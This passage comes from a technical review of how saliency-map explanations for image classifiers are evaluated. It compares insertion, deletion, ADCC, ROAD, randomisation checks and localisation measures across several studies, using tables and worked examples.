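Unconstrained EQO can produce almost any class from nothing, so some of its insertion score on real photographs could come from invented patterns. The test doesn't show how much. A photograph of a bird also contains real evidence for the bird, and the optimiser may rely mostly on that evidence.

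VM and IBM nearly always pass, as does the FGVis rule, which let through 0.1% on each network when Zhang and McMillan ran it inside EQO. They pass because a black image contains almost nothing for the network to recognise, so producing a class requires new activations, which all three rules block. A rule that discarded every gradient would also pass, because the optimiser could not find anything. The test is good at exposing an optimiser that invents evidence, but passing it does not show that the map of an ordinary photograph marks the right pixels.

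AVM shows how much the choice of constraint matters. On VGG16 it still produces 95.2% of the target classes, slightly more than with no constraint. This makes sense because AVM sets a lower limit on each activation but no upper limit. Most clean values on a black image are low, so the lower limit restricts very little.

Judged only by cosine similarity on real photographs, however, AVM appears to preserve the original computation about as well as IBM does. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, AVM scores 0.628, compared with 0.658 for IBM and 0.344 with no constraint. In a middle layer, AVM scores slightly higher than IBM, at 0.647 against 0.633.

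This is partly because cosine similarity ignores overall strength. If the clean activations of three units are 1, 2 and 0, and the masked image gives 2, 4 and 0, the cosine similarity is 1 even though every active unit has doubled, while the MSE is 1.67. AVM allows this kind of amplification, and its MSE on VGG16 is 0.952, clearly worse than IBM's 0.629. But that MSE doesn't indicate a failure as complete as 95.2%, since it is much closer to IBM's value than to the 3.619 of unconstrained EQO.

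AVM's results on other networks are harder to explain. ResNet-50 has shortcuts and GoogLeNet has parallel branches, while AlexNet and VGG16 pass everything through a single chain of layers. Zhang and McMillan suggest that increases can build up from layer to layer in a chain, whereas a shortcut may limit them. But AVM produced 20.7% of the target classes on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network that also has shortcuts, so shortcuts alone don't explain the results. ConvNeXt-Tiny also uses a smoother activation function than ReLU and a different kind of normalisation. VM was reliable on this network as well, at 0.1%.

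### Removing the channels behind the original prediction

Similar activations do not prove that the network uses them in the same way. Zhang and McMillan therefore also intervened on the network. They identified the channels that supported the prediction on the original image, switched those channels off while the network processed the masked image, and measured how much of the class score survived:

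ρ = score with the supporting channels off / score with all channels on.

Suppose two masked images both give the class a score of 0.80. Turning off the supporting channels lowers the first score to 0.08 and the second to 0.72. The first image has a ρ of 0.1, so its score depends almost entirely on the channels that mattered originally. The second has a ρ of 0.9, so its score comes mostly from other channels, even though the two images do equally well on insertion.

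A low ρ alone would be ambiguous, because losing many channels at once could damage any prediction. The control is to switch off randomly chosen channels instead. A low ρ is evidence about the route only if removing the supporting channels lowers the score more than removing random ones does. Otherwise, it shows only that the masked image was fragile.

Zhang and McMillan conclude from this intervention that the constrained masks depend on the same channels as the original prediction, and they describe IBM as giving up some of this dependence for a higher insertion score. The intervention is stronger evidence than activation matching because it shows what the score depends on, not just what the activations look like. But it isn't fully independent of the method, since an optimiser that discourages departures from the clean activations will tend to leave the original channels in use.

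The intervention also shares a weakness with Ablation-CAM, because zeroing channels can put the later layers in an unusual state. The random-channel control only partly corrects for this, since the supporting channels are probably more active on the image than random ones, so zeroing them disturbs the network more. A fairer control would zero channels with similar activations that did not support the class.

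### Constraining early or late layers

Zhang and McMillan also applied VM to only part of VGG16. The layer numbers run up to 30, apparently because they count ReLUs and pooling steps along with the 13 convolutional layers, so layers 1–4 contain only the first few filters. Higher scores are better for insertion and cosine similarity, and lower scores are better for deletion and MSE.

| Layers constrained | Insertion | Deletion | MSE | Cosine similarity |
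|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.550 | 0.114 | 0.610 | 0.664 |
| 1–8 | 0.544 | 0.113 | 0.584 | 0.673 |
| 1–16 | 0.525 | 0.113 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| 16–30 | 0.430 | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.603 |
| All | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 | 0.688 |

Constraining only the first layers provides most of the benefit, reducing the MSE in the last layer from 3.619 to 0.610. Extending the constraint to the whole network reduces the MSE by only another 0.065 and lowers the insertion score by 0.038.

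Constraining only the late layers works less well. The insertion score falls to 0.430 and the maps become diffuse, whereas constraining the early layers keeps them coherent. Zhang and McMillan attribute this to deviations in early layers, which spread forwards and reach the constrained layers too late to be corrected. Constraining the early layers may also work better for a simpler reason. Early filters respond to edges a few pixels wide, and scattered mask pixels produce many such edges, so blocking new activations in the early layers removes the benefit of scattering the pixels.

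The contrast is smaller on some measures. Constraining only the late layers still reduces the MSE from 3.619 to 0.717, most of the way to the best value, and gives the lowest deletion score in the table. Zhang and McMillan judged the coherence of these maps by eye rather than by the size of connected regions. The result supports constraining the early layers but does not establish that constraining the late ones is useless.

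### What the clean activations leave out

All the ClipGrad rules use the clean computation as the standard. That is reasonable for explaining a single prediction, but not everything the network computed on the original image was relevant to the class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, many units respond to the cat. Hiding the cat should switch them off and may well raise the probability of "dog". VM blocks gradients that would push those units below their clean values, which weakens the gradient signal for hiding the cat.

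In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and McMillan objected that simply matching the activations of the two images would discourage the removal of irrelevant features. IBM avoids this problem because it lets the activations of units that were on fall freely, but it also produced more fragmented maps than VM. Some of VM's extra coherence could come from leaving irrelevant features visible, though the area penalty limits this by fixing how much of the image each mask may show.

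The reference causes a further difficulty because an image with 90% of its pixels replaced by one colour is unnatural, and its activations cannot match those of a full photograph however good the mask is. ClipGrad makes the optimiser less likely to exploit the network's reaction to the reference, but that reaction is still part of the class output being maximised. Missingness bias can therefore still affect which pixels look important.

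Finally, a connected region need not lie on the object. Zhang and McMillan measured the size of the largest region but not its overlap with the labelled object, so a single patch of grass beneath a cow would score as well as the cow. An earlier version of the paper called the constrained maps object-focused, based on example pictures. The 2026 revision claims only that, in its examples, the constraint reduces large-scale fragmentation while some pixel-level texture remains. This effect also varies with the network, since IBM's maps were more diffuse on ResNet-50 than on VGG16, the only network for which Zhang and McMillan counted the connected regions.

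## Do insertion, deletion and average drop measure faithfulness?

Insertion, deletion and average drop measure how a network's output changes when part of an image is removed. This is relevant to faithfulness, but the scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels and on the shape of the removed area. Optimising the insertion score without constraints has produced fragmented maps with very high scores. Even among ordinary methods, which don't optimise the score, rankings can reverse when the protocol changes.

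### Six methods under one protocol

Scores are comparable only if they use the same images, target classes and references. Zhang and McMillan therefore recomputed all their maps on the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network, explained the class the network predicted, and filled removed pixels with zeros. The table includes Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivatives over a series of images between a reference image (often black) and the photograph, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the reference.

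| Method | VGG16, insertion | VGG16, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Score-CAM | 0.486 | 0.101 | 0.554 | 0.145 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Plain gradient | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |

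The gradient-free methods, Score-CAM and RISE, do not consistently score better than Grad-CAM. Score-CAM's insertion score is 0.033 higher than Grad-CAM's on VGG16 but slightly lower on ResNet-50, and their deletion scores are almost equal. RISE has a lower insertion score than both methods on each network. It also scored lower than Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Tiny (0.541 versus 0.588).

Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score on both networks, and the same is true on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011. Both scores use the same pixel ranking, so they can't both be a simple measure of how faithful that ranking is.

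### Why RISE trails Grad-CAM in one study and leads in another

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) proposes a method for explaining very large images, and also compares existing methods on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, one per class. On ResNet-50, RISE had a better insertion score than Grad-CAM.

| Map | Zhang and McMillan | Danese and colleagues | Difference |
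|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.736 | +0.256 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.685 | +0.122 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.553 | 0.672 | +0.119 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.626 | +0.231 |
| Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.467 | +0.210 |

The two studies' deletion scores for RISE and Grad-CAM++ on VGG16 and ResNet-50 never differ by more than 0.014. RISE on ResNet-50, for example, scores 0.125 in one study and 0.130 in the other. Differences in the photographs, the trained weights or the number of RISE masks would normally affect deletion too, so they probably don't explain the reversal.

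The cause is therefore most likely something that affects only insertion, such as the starting image. Zhang and McMillan start with a constant zero image, whereas Danese and colleagues start with a blurred copy of the photograph, as Petsiuk and colleagues did. In a separate test on 500 photographs, Zhang and McMillan found that a blurred reference raised the insertion score of their value-matching maps from 0.487 to 0.628, and that of the fragmented, unconstrained maps from 0.682 to 0.888. They made new maps for each reference, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the starting image, but the changes are about as large as those in the table.

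The starting image could also explain why some methods gain more than others. On a blank canvas, every restored group of pixels has a sharp edge. A CAM map restores a few large areas, while a gradient map restores thousands of dots and RISE may add stray patches of background. A blurred starting image softens these edges, so it should improve the scores of scattered maps most. Scoring the same maps from both starting images would test this.

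Insertion can start from a blurred copy of the photograph or from a blank canvas, and neither is the correct one. The blurred copy still contains the colours and rough layout of the scene, so insertion measures where the network needs fine detail. With a blank canvas, insertion measures which regions are enough by themselves, but it tests the network on images unlike anything in the training data.

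### A random map and a bright spot in the middle

Danese and colleagues included two controls that use neither the photograph's content nor the network. One ranks pixels at random, and the other is a bright spot at the centre that fades towards the edges. The table compares them with some established methods, including occlusion, which hides one square at a time, and PartitionSHAP, which estimates values similar to Shapley values for regions it repeatedly divides.

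| Map | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | VGG16, insertion | VGG16, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.352 | 0.152 | 0.239 | 0.090 |
| Centre spot | 0.576 | 0.194 | 0.507 | 0.169 |
| Occlusion | 0.655 | 0.192 | 0.615 | 0.107 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.672 | 0.156 | 0.582 | 0.113 |
| RISE | 0.736 | 0.130 | 0.675 | 0.115 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.734 | 0.066 | 0.659 | 0.051 |

The centre spot does surprisingly well on insertion. On ResNet-50 it beats the plain gradient map, and its lead over the random map is 58% of RISE's. ImageNet photographs tend to show the object near the middle, so any map with a large central blob gets much of its insertion score just from the blob's position. The insertion results are still evidence for RISE, which scores 0.160 higher than the centre spot on ResNet-50 and 0.168 higher on VGG16.

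On deletion, the random map beats the centre spot on both networks, and on VGG16 it beats 11 of the 13 perturbation-based methods in the study, including RISE. Yet RISE's ranking clearly contains at least as much information as a random one, given its large lead on insertion. The random map scores well because removing pixels at random damages the whole picture at once, so the class probability collapses even if most of the evidence is still there.

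This matches the earlier finding by Balasubramanian and Feizi that hiding random patches reduced accuracy more than hiding the most important ones. A deletion score therefore means little without a random control, which should ideally have the same spatial structure as the map. A map made for a different photograph could serve as the control, because it would keep the blob-like structure but have no connection to the image.

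### Do scattered pixels help or hurt deletion?

The random control suggests that noise in a map improves deletion. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, argue the opposite. Their method is a gradient-based CAM that gives each location its own weight, and its multi-scale version combines a coarse layer with a finer one. On brain scans, the multi-scale version scored 0.510 on deletion, worse than the 0.453 of the coarse layer alone. They explain that deletion with the finer map removes scattered pixels, which degrades the image less coherently than removing one connected blob.

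Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results on photographs don't support this as a general rule. On PASCAL VOC, the multi-scale version again produced the finer map but did slightly better on deletion (0.349 against 0.353). They consider the effect specific to medical images, where replacing tissue takes the scan far outside the training data. That is possible, but the two versions also rank different regions highest. Testing the explanation would require changing how scattered a map is without changing the regions it marks.

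Danese and colleagues come closer to such a test. Their method, WaFR, hides random sets of patches and uses regression to estimate each patch's effect on the class score. The regression can describe these effects patch by patch or with wavelets, patterns that cover blocks of neighbouring patches and so favour coherent maps. Removing the wavelets improved deletion by 0.012 on ResNet-50 and 0.005 on VGG16, and worsened insertion by 0.019 and 0.026. The differences are small, but they are in the direction expected from the random control.

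However, scatter alone cannot explain the scores of Integrated Gradients. Its deletion score on ResNet-50 is 0.065, less than half of the random map's 0.152. These numbers come from different studies, but the studies' deletion scores for the methods they share are close enough for a rough comparison. Unconstrained EQO also makes scattered maps, but its deletion score is 0.207, worse than random, so it evidently matters a great deal which pixels a map highlights.

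Integrated Gradients estimates how much the class score would change if each pixel moved to a reference value, and deletion moves the highest-ranked pixels to a reference value. If the two references are similar, the test closely matches what the map estimates, which may explain the low deletion score. Deleting those pixels resembles an adversarial attack. The low deletion score shows that the network is sensitive to them, but the low insertion score shows that they aren't enough to support the class on a blank image.

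SmoothGrad scored better than the plain gradient map on both insertion and deletion for both networks, although the gain in VGG16 deletion was only 0.001. With WaFR, the more coherent maps scored better on insertion but worse on deletion. Noise has no fixed effect on the scores, so neither score can be used to measure noise.

### Random removal beats Grad-CAM on leaves

The weakness of deletion was even clearer in a study of plant diseases. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants, photographed against a uniform background. They scored Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps on 200 test images, with a blurred copy of each image as the reference. Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.356 and Grad-CAM++ 0.340, where lower is better, but random removal did better than both, at 0.225.

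Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence covers much of it, so removing one compact area leaves plenty of diseased tissue visible. They consider insertion the more informative test for these photographs because both Grad-CAM maps did better than random on it, at 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

Their explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete. Random removal also creates a fine mixture of sharp and blurred pixels, and this network is sensitive to fine noise. In a separate test, moderate additive noise cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 67.3%, whereas accuracy stayed above 90% at every level of blur except the strongest. The network may simply be robust to a compact blurred patch.

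Insertion isn't a strong test here either. The random ranking already scores 0.902, so either map could improve on it by at most 0.098, and neither does so by more than 0.030. The results show that a score can mostly reflect how a network reacts to damaged images, so they don't establish that Grad-CAM fails on leaves.

### How a nearly all-ones map wins on average drop

Average drop has a more basic flaw, because a map with high values everywhere scores well simply by preserving the photograph. The fake map in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* is 1 everywhere except for a single corner pixel, so the network receives almost the original image. The probability hardly changes, and the map's average drop was below 0.4%.

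Increase in confidence has the same problem, because it counts every rise in probability, however small, and changing one corner pixel often raises the probability slightly. This trick does not work on insertion and deletion, because they use only the ranking of pixels, and nearly all pixels in the fake map are tied.

The paper's reply is ADCC (Average DCC), the combined score from the Recipro-CAM tests. Its three parts, each between 0 and 1, are average drop, complexity (the map's mean value) and coherency, which is the rescaled correlation between the map and a second map of the faded image. ADCC is their harmonic mean after reversing average drop and complexity, for which lower is better:

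ADCC = 3 / [ 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average drop) ].

A harmonic mean is low if any one of its components is very low. In a 224 × 224 fake map with one zero, the complexity is 50,175/50,176, so the second term in the brackets is 50,176. Even with perfect coherency and no drop, the ADCC is only 0.00006.

Byun and Lee's results for Recipro-CAM don't directly show how much coherency contributed to the ADCC scores. Solving the ADCC formula for coherency gives the values below, listed beside those scores, all in per cent.

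| Method | VGG16, coherency | VGG16, ADCC | ResNet-50, coherency | ResNet-50, ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 69 | 53.52 | 83 | 75.27 |
| Score-CAM | 94 | 81.66 | 98 | 78.14 |
| Recipro-CAM | 92 | 80.27 | 97 | 80.84 |

The two gradient-free methods beat Grad-CAM on both networks, partly because their maps change less when recomputed on the faded image. On ResNet-50, Recipro-CAM also beats Score-CAM, but only because its maps are darker; Score-CAM has the smaller average drop and slightly higher coherency.

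It is questionable to prefer a map because it is darker. Squaring the values of a map that ranges from 0 to 1 darkens it and lowers its complexity, but leaves the ranking of the values unchanged. Squaring also changes the average drop, so a purely cosmetic choice can raise or lower ADCC.

Coherency can also reward a map for having no connection to the network. The centre spot is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1. If its mean value were 0.2, it would beat Grad-CAM's ADCC on ResNet-50 as long as its average drop stayed below about 42%. ADCC penalises the all-ones map, but a fixed, compact map could still score well, so ADCC needs a centre control too.

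Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out average drop and increase in confidence, citing a 2024 analysis by Zhang and colleagues that found a flaw in both measures.

### Removing pixels without leaving holes

ADCC fades the image in the usual way, while ROAD, introduced by Rong and colleagues in 2022, changes what replaces the removed pixels. According to Danese and colleagues, deletion scores can reflect the shape of the removed region instead of its content. ROAD therefore fills each missing pixel with a value estimated from its neighbours and adds a little noise. This leaves no sharp outline around the filled area, so the network should react less to the removal itself.

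This changed some of their conclusions. Removing WaFR's wavelets had improved the ordinary deletion score on ResNet-50 by 0.012, but under ROAD the difference was within 0.001. Another version also removed the wavelets, and hid patches with plain grey instead of the local average colour. It scored 0.012 better than the full method on ordinary deletion but 0.019 worse under ROAD. At least part of the ordinary deletion score was apparently an artefact of the holes.

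ROAD also reversed the ranking of two gradient-free methods. On ResNet-50, PartitionSHAP had a slightly better deletion score than WaFR (0.066 against 0.069), but WaFR had a better ROAD score (0.139 against 0.148). Occlusion scored worst, at 0.266, among the seven other perturbation-based methods tested with ROAD on this network.

ROAD may be biased against speckled maps. A single missing pixel between intact neighbours is easy to reconstruct, unlike the interior of a large missing area. Removing scattered pixels could therefore have almost no effect at first, even if those pixels mattered. Ordinary deletion tends to have the opposite bias.

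Zhang and McMillan report that Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2025) show that removing pixels can create unnatural images that distort the rankings, and instead use adversarial perturbations to keep the test images closer to the training data. This avoids flat areas and visible holes. But adversarial changes usually follow the network's gradients, so the test might favour maps that mark gradient-sensitive pixels. Zhang and McMillan suggest that this approach or ROAD might also limit pathway rerouting, but they tested neither.

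### Checks that don't rank pixels

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced the weight-randomisation test that RectGrad failed. It compares the maps before and after randomising the network's weights, and does not require ranking the pixels.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the test on 60 brain scans with five random draws of the weights. The table shows the strength of the rank correlation between the original map and the map after they randomised only the classifier head. A value near 1 means the map hardly depends on the head.

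| Method | Correlation after randomising the head |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

Eigen-CAM is the only gradient-free method in this test, and its result follows from its definition because it never uses the head. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient but discards negative gradients. The positive parts of random gradients, averaged over many channels, are about the same everywhere, so the map is close to a sum of the activations. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, which may explain its high correlation.

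LayerCAM's problem barely affects its insertion and deletion scores. On brain scans from the same collection, it scored 0.806 on insertion and 0.492 on deletion, only a little worse than Grad-CAM's 0.823 and 0.465. A map can therefore score well while depending mostly on features in the image and hardly on how the classifier uses them. Eigen-CAM scored clearly worse on both, at 0.706 and 0.556.

In the leaf study, conversely, Grad-CAM scored worse than random removal on deletion, but its maps did depend on what the network had learned. They became almost uniform when Mandal and colleagues randomised the network's head and final stage.

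For Score-CAM, the evidence is still only the pictures in the original paper, with no measurement. The correlation should depend on the software. It should be high if the softmax over channels receives class probabilities, because the map is then nearly a plain average, and much lower if the softmax receives logits.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map of random numbers, drawn anew each time, would pass perfectly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that when they randomised deeper layers, most methods differed from each other by less than the variation between random draws. They use the test only to identify maps that fail it.

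Changing the target class is a gentler check because it leaves the network intact. Danese and colleagues placed four photographs of different classes in a grid and explained each class in turn. On average, 84.6% of the positive weight from KernelSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, fell on the photograph of the target class, compared with 65.5% for Occlusion and 28.0% for RISE. A random map would get 25%. RISE's maps may still depend on the class despite this poor result, because their constant background level can hide real differences between classes. Eigen-CAM and LaFAM would produce the same map for all four classes by design.

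Another check, μFidelity, hides random sets of patches and measures the rank correlation between their weight in the map and the fall in the class score. It doesn't remove the most important pixels first, but it still requires a reference.

| Map | ResNet-50, μFidelity | VGG16, μFidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.050 | −0.043 |
| Centre spot | 0.184 | 0.172 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.360 | 0.435 |
| RISE | 0.382 | 0.386 |
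| PartitionSHAP | 0.494 | 0.533 |

The random map scores close to zero, as expected, and all three methods clearly beat the centre spot. RISE does better than Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 but worse on VGG16, so the gradient-free method isn't consistently better on this test either.

Zhang and McMillan also applied their channel test to ordinary maps. When they switched off the supporting channels of VGG16, RISE and Score-CAM kept 36% of their insertion scores and Grad-CAM kept 39%, while unconstrained EQO kept 79%. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed the scores.

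So RISE, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM don't have the rerouting problem that optimisation created. But the channel test can't rank ordinary maps by quality. Integrated Gradients also kept 36% of its insertion score on VGG16, although its original score was only 0.098.

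## Measuring noise, coherence and object focus

Some measures use only the finished map, or compare it with a hand-drawn outline of the object. They avoid missingness bias because the network doesn't have to process an altered image, but they don't test what the network used.

### Entropy and sparsity

Let p_i be the share of a map's total weight that falls on pixel i, using absolute values. The entropy of the map is

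H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i.

The entropy of a saliency map is 0 if one pixel has all the weight and ln d if d pixels share it equally. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) calls this quantity complexity, since an explanation that involves every pixel is hard to take in. The Gini index, by contrast, is higher for sparser maps. Bhusal and colleagues used it for their adversarially trained networks, and *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) had already used it for the same purpose.

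According to *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention* (2025), sparser maps are easier for people to understand. But entropy and the Gini index can't fully measure how understandable a map is, because they ignore where the pixels are. Shuffling a map's pixels at random changes neither value.

### Two maps with the same sparsity

Two example 4 × 4 maps each have four cells at 1 and twelve at 0. The scattered map has (1, 0, 1, 0) in its first and third rows and zeros elsewhere. The connected map has (1, 1, 0, 0) in each of its top two rows and zeros below.

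Two further measures take the arrangement into account. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring cells:

TV = Σ |M(i+1, j) − M(i, j)| + Σ |M(i, j+1) − M(i, j)|.

The connected-region share is the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels (here the top four) that lies in the largest connected region. It showed how fragmented the maps from unconstrained EQO were.

| Measure | Scattered map | Connected map |
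|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 12 | 4 |
| Connected-region share | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gini index after averaging 2 × 2 blocks | 0 | 0.75 |

The last row follows *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026), which recalculates sparsity at several spatial scales. Averaging spreads the scattered map evenly over the four blocks but leaves the connected map in a single block. This result depends on how the connected square lines up with the blocks. If the square moved one cell down and one to the right, each block would contain a quarter of it and the index would again be 0.

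Entropy can also reflect how pixels are arranged. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) extends a different entropy, which measures how varied the brightness values are, to pairs of pixels a fixed distance apart. In the example, the entropy of horizontally neighbouring pairs is 1.01 in the scattered map and 0.87 in the connected one.

The connected-region share is the most direct measure of spatial coherence (ADCC's "coherency" measures the similarity between two maps). But it penalises a correct map of two separate dogs, which can score only about 0.5 if the dogs are the same size. It also favours CAM methods, because enlarging a 7 × 7 grid turns every bright cell into a connected patch of about 1,000 pixels.

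### Total variation and the checkerboard

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) used total variation to measure checkerboard-patterned speckle in gradient maps of hidden layers. The pattern comes from convolutions that move two pixels at a time. With a 2 × 2 filter, each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. If the weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three, even on a blank image.

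Multiplying a map by ten multiplies its total variation by ten, so Herdt and colleagues first subtract the map's mean and divide by the mean absolute value. In the 4 × 4 example, the total variation is then 32 for the scattered map and 10.7 for the connected one.

To remove the pattern, they replaced all but the first of these convolutions with a smoother path, trained to give the same output. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the maps had lower total variation. They then tested the maps with DeepLift, which attributes a change in output relative to a reference input. Averaged over the ImageNet networks and their hidden layers, the insertion score improved by 2.14%, but the deletion score got 11.8% worse.

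Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on some pixels more than on their neighbours because of how it skips positions. If so, part of the checkerboard correctly describes the network, and the smoother maps describe a slightly different network. A map with high total variation is rough but not necessarily wrong.

### Agreement between runs

Correlation is one way to compare the maps from two independent runs. If V is the variance across the pixels of the map that infinitely many masks would give, and E is the variance of the sampling error, the expected correlation is approximately

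r = V / (V + E).

Another option is to compare the highest-ranked pixels, T_1 and T_2, from the two runs:

overlap = (pixels in both T_1 and T_2) / (pixels in T_1 or T_2).

*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* uses this top-K overlap, along with rank correlation, to compare maps from different networks, but both measures work equally well for comparing repeated runs. Two unrelated selections of 20% of the pixels share 4% of the image on average and together cover 36%, so an overlap of 0.11 means no agreement beyond chance.

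The table compares the measures with the four meanings of noise from the first section.

| Measure | Speckle | Sampling noise | Masking artefacts | Unused regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, Gini index | no | no | no | no |
| Total variation | yes | only if fine-grained | no | no |
| Connected-region share | yes | only if it splits the top pixels | no | no |
| Agreement between runs | no | yes | no | no |

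Entropy and the Gini index respond to how widely the weight is spread, which noise can change but so can the size of the object. Total variation misses most of the sampling noise in RISE, whose errors form soft patches. Masking artefacts require a comparison between references, and unused regions require a network whose evidence is known, such as the one with the blind strip. (ConvAD's noise score, the share of pixels one can delete without changing the class, measures redundancy instead.)

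### The pointing game, the energy share and outline overlap

Measures of object focus compare the map with a box or outline around the labelled object. The oldest of the three common ones is the pointing game, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on an object of the target class. The accuracy for each class is

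hits / (hits + misses),

and the final score is the average over classes. Zhang and colleagues also accepted peaks up to 15 pixels outside the object, to be fair to CAM maps only seven cells wide. Danese and colleagues dropped this tolerance and chose at random between tied peaks. If any tied pixel on the object counted as a hit, a uniform map would get a perfect score.

*CAMERAS* (2021) objects that the pointing game ignores everything except the map's peak. The energy-based version from the Score-CAM tests uses the whole map by measuring the share of its total weight that falls inside the box.

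The common CAM methods differ little in this energy share. Score-CAM leads Grad-CAM by 15.6 points in its own paper, but by 3.4 points in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) and 0.4 points on VGG16 in *IS-CAM* (2020), where all six methods score between 42.46% and 43.17%. Such small differences are plausible because the methods add up much the same feature maps and differ mainly in the weights.

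The energy share also depends on where a method sets the zero point of its maps. On VisA, a set of photographs of defective products, RISE was the best of the methods Danese and colleagues tested at ranking pixels around the defect. But its energy share was 0.021, about the same as a random map's 0.019, because the constant background in its maps hid almost all of their object focus. Keeping only the top 0.1% of pixels and setting the rest to zero raised the share to 0.585.

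A uniform map gets an energy share equal to the fraction of the image that the box covers. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divide the energy share by that fraction to get the lift, which is 1 at chance level. On PASCAL VOC, where the objects fill 44.4% of the image on average, Eigen-CAM had a median energy share of 49.4% but a lift of only 1.02. On brain scans, Grad-CAM's share was only 3.4% because the tumours are tiny, but its lift was 1.65.

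The remaining measure is overlap with the object's outline or box. Select the pixels above a threshold, often half the map's maximum, and compute

overlap = (selected pixels on the object) / (pixels selected or on the object).

Overlap scores are higher for maps that fill the object. If an object covers half the image, a map that selects a tenth of the image, all of it on the object, scores 0.2, while a map that selects 80% of the image, including the whole object, scores 0.625. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM++ accordingly had a higher overlap than HiResCAM (42.75% against 34.81%) but a lower lift (1.40 against 1.63).

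### What centred photographs do to these tests

Centred subjects make these tests easier, just as they helped the centre spot on insertion. A control by Zhang and colleagues that always points at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007. This was slightly better than the 68.1% that layer-wise relevance propagation, an established explanation method, scored on one of their networks.

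On a harder subset, with small objects and at least one object of another class in the picture, the centre control fell to 42.6%, while CAM on GoogLeNet fell from 80.8% to 61.9%. CAM's lead over the control grew from 11 to 19 points. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the centre control scored only 27.7% even on the full set.

Danese and colleagues ran the pointing game and its energy-based version on 247 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. As a centre control, they used the soft bright spot from the insertion tests. HSIC, a gradient-free method, measures how strongly the output depends on whether each patch is visible. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

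| Map | Pointing game | Energy share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre spot | 0.692 ± 0.057 | 0.500 ± 0.037 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.806 ± 0.049 | 0.486 ± 0.031 |
| HSIC | 0.814 ± 0.049 | 0.662 ± 0.029 |

On the pointing game, Grad-CAM++ clearly beats a centre spot that is the same for every photograph, so its peak does respond to where the object is. But its energy share is no better than the spot's, even though the evaluation followed the usual rule of leaving out boxes that cover more than half the image. HSIC achieves a higher energy share on the same photographs.

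An energy share of 0.486 might look like good localisation without the centre spot for comparison. In the last section's grids of four photographs, the spot spreads equally over all four and scores 0.250, which is chance level.

### Covering the object and finding the evidence

A saliency map can locate an object without covering all of it. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the method with the best pointing score had an error rate of 57.0% at drawing a box around the main object, because it highlighted only the most distinctive part. A simpler version of the method, which usually pointed less accurately, had an error rate of 38.7%.

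Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, found a similar split involving Score-CAM. Shu's method turns each channel into an image by carrying its activations back to the pixels through the network's derivatives, so it is not gradient-free. It learns to rescale the signal along the way so that the channel images together reproduce the photograph. To make the saliency map, it multiplies each channel image by the classifier's weight for the class, adds the results, and takes the strength of the sum at each pixel.

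The table shows results for ConvNeXt-Base on the CUB bird photographs.

| Method | Overlap with the outline | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.401 | 0.614 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.345 | 0.705 |
| Score-CAM | 0.576 | 0.544 |
| Shu's method | 0.319 | 0.888 |

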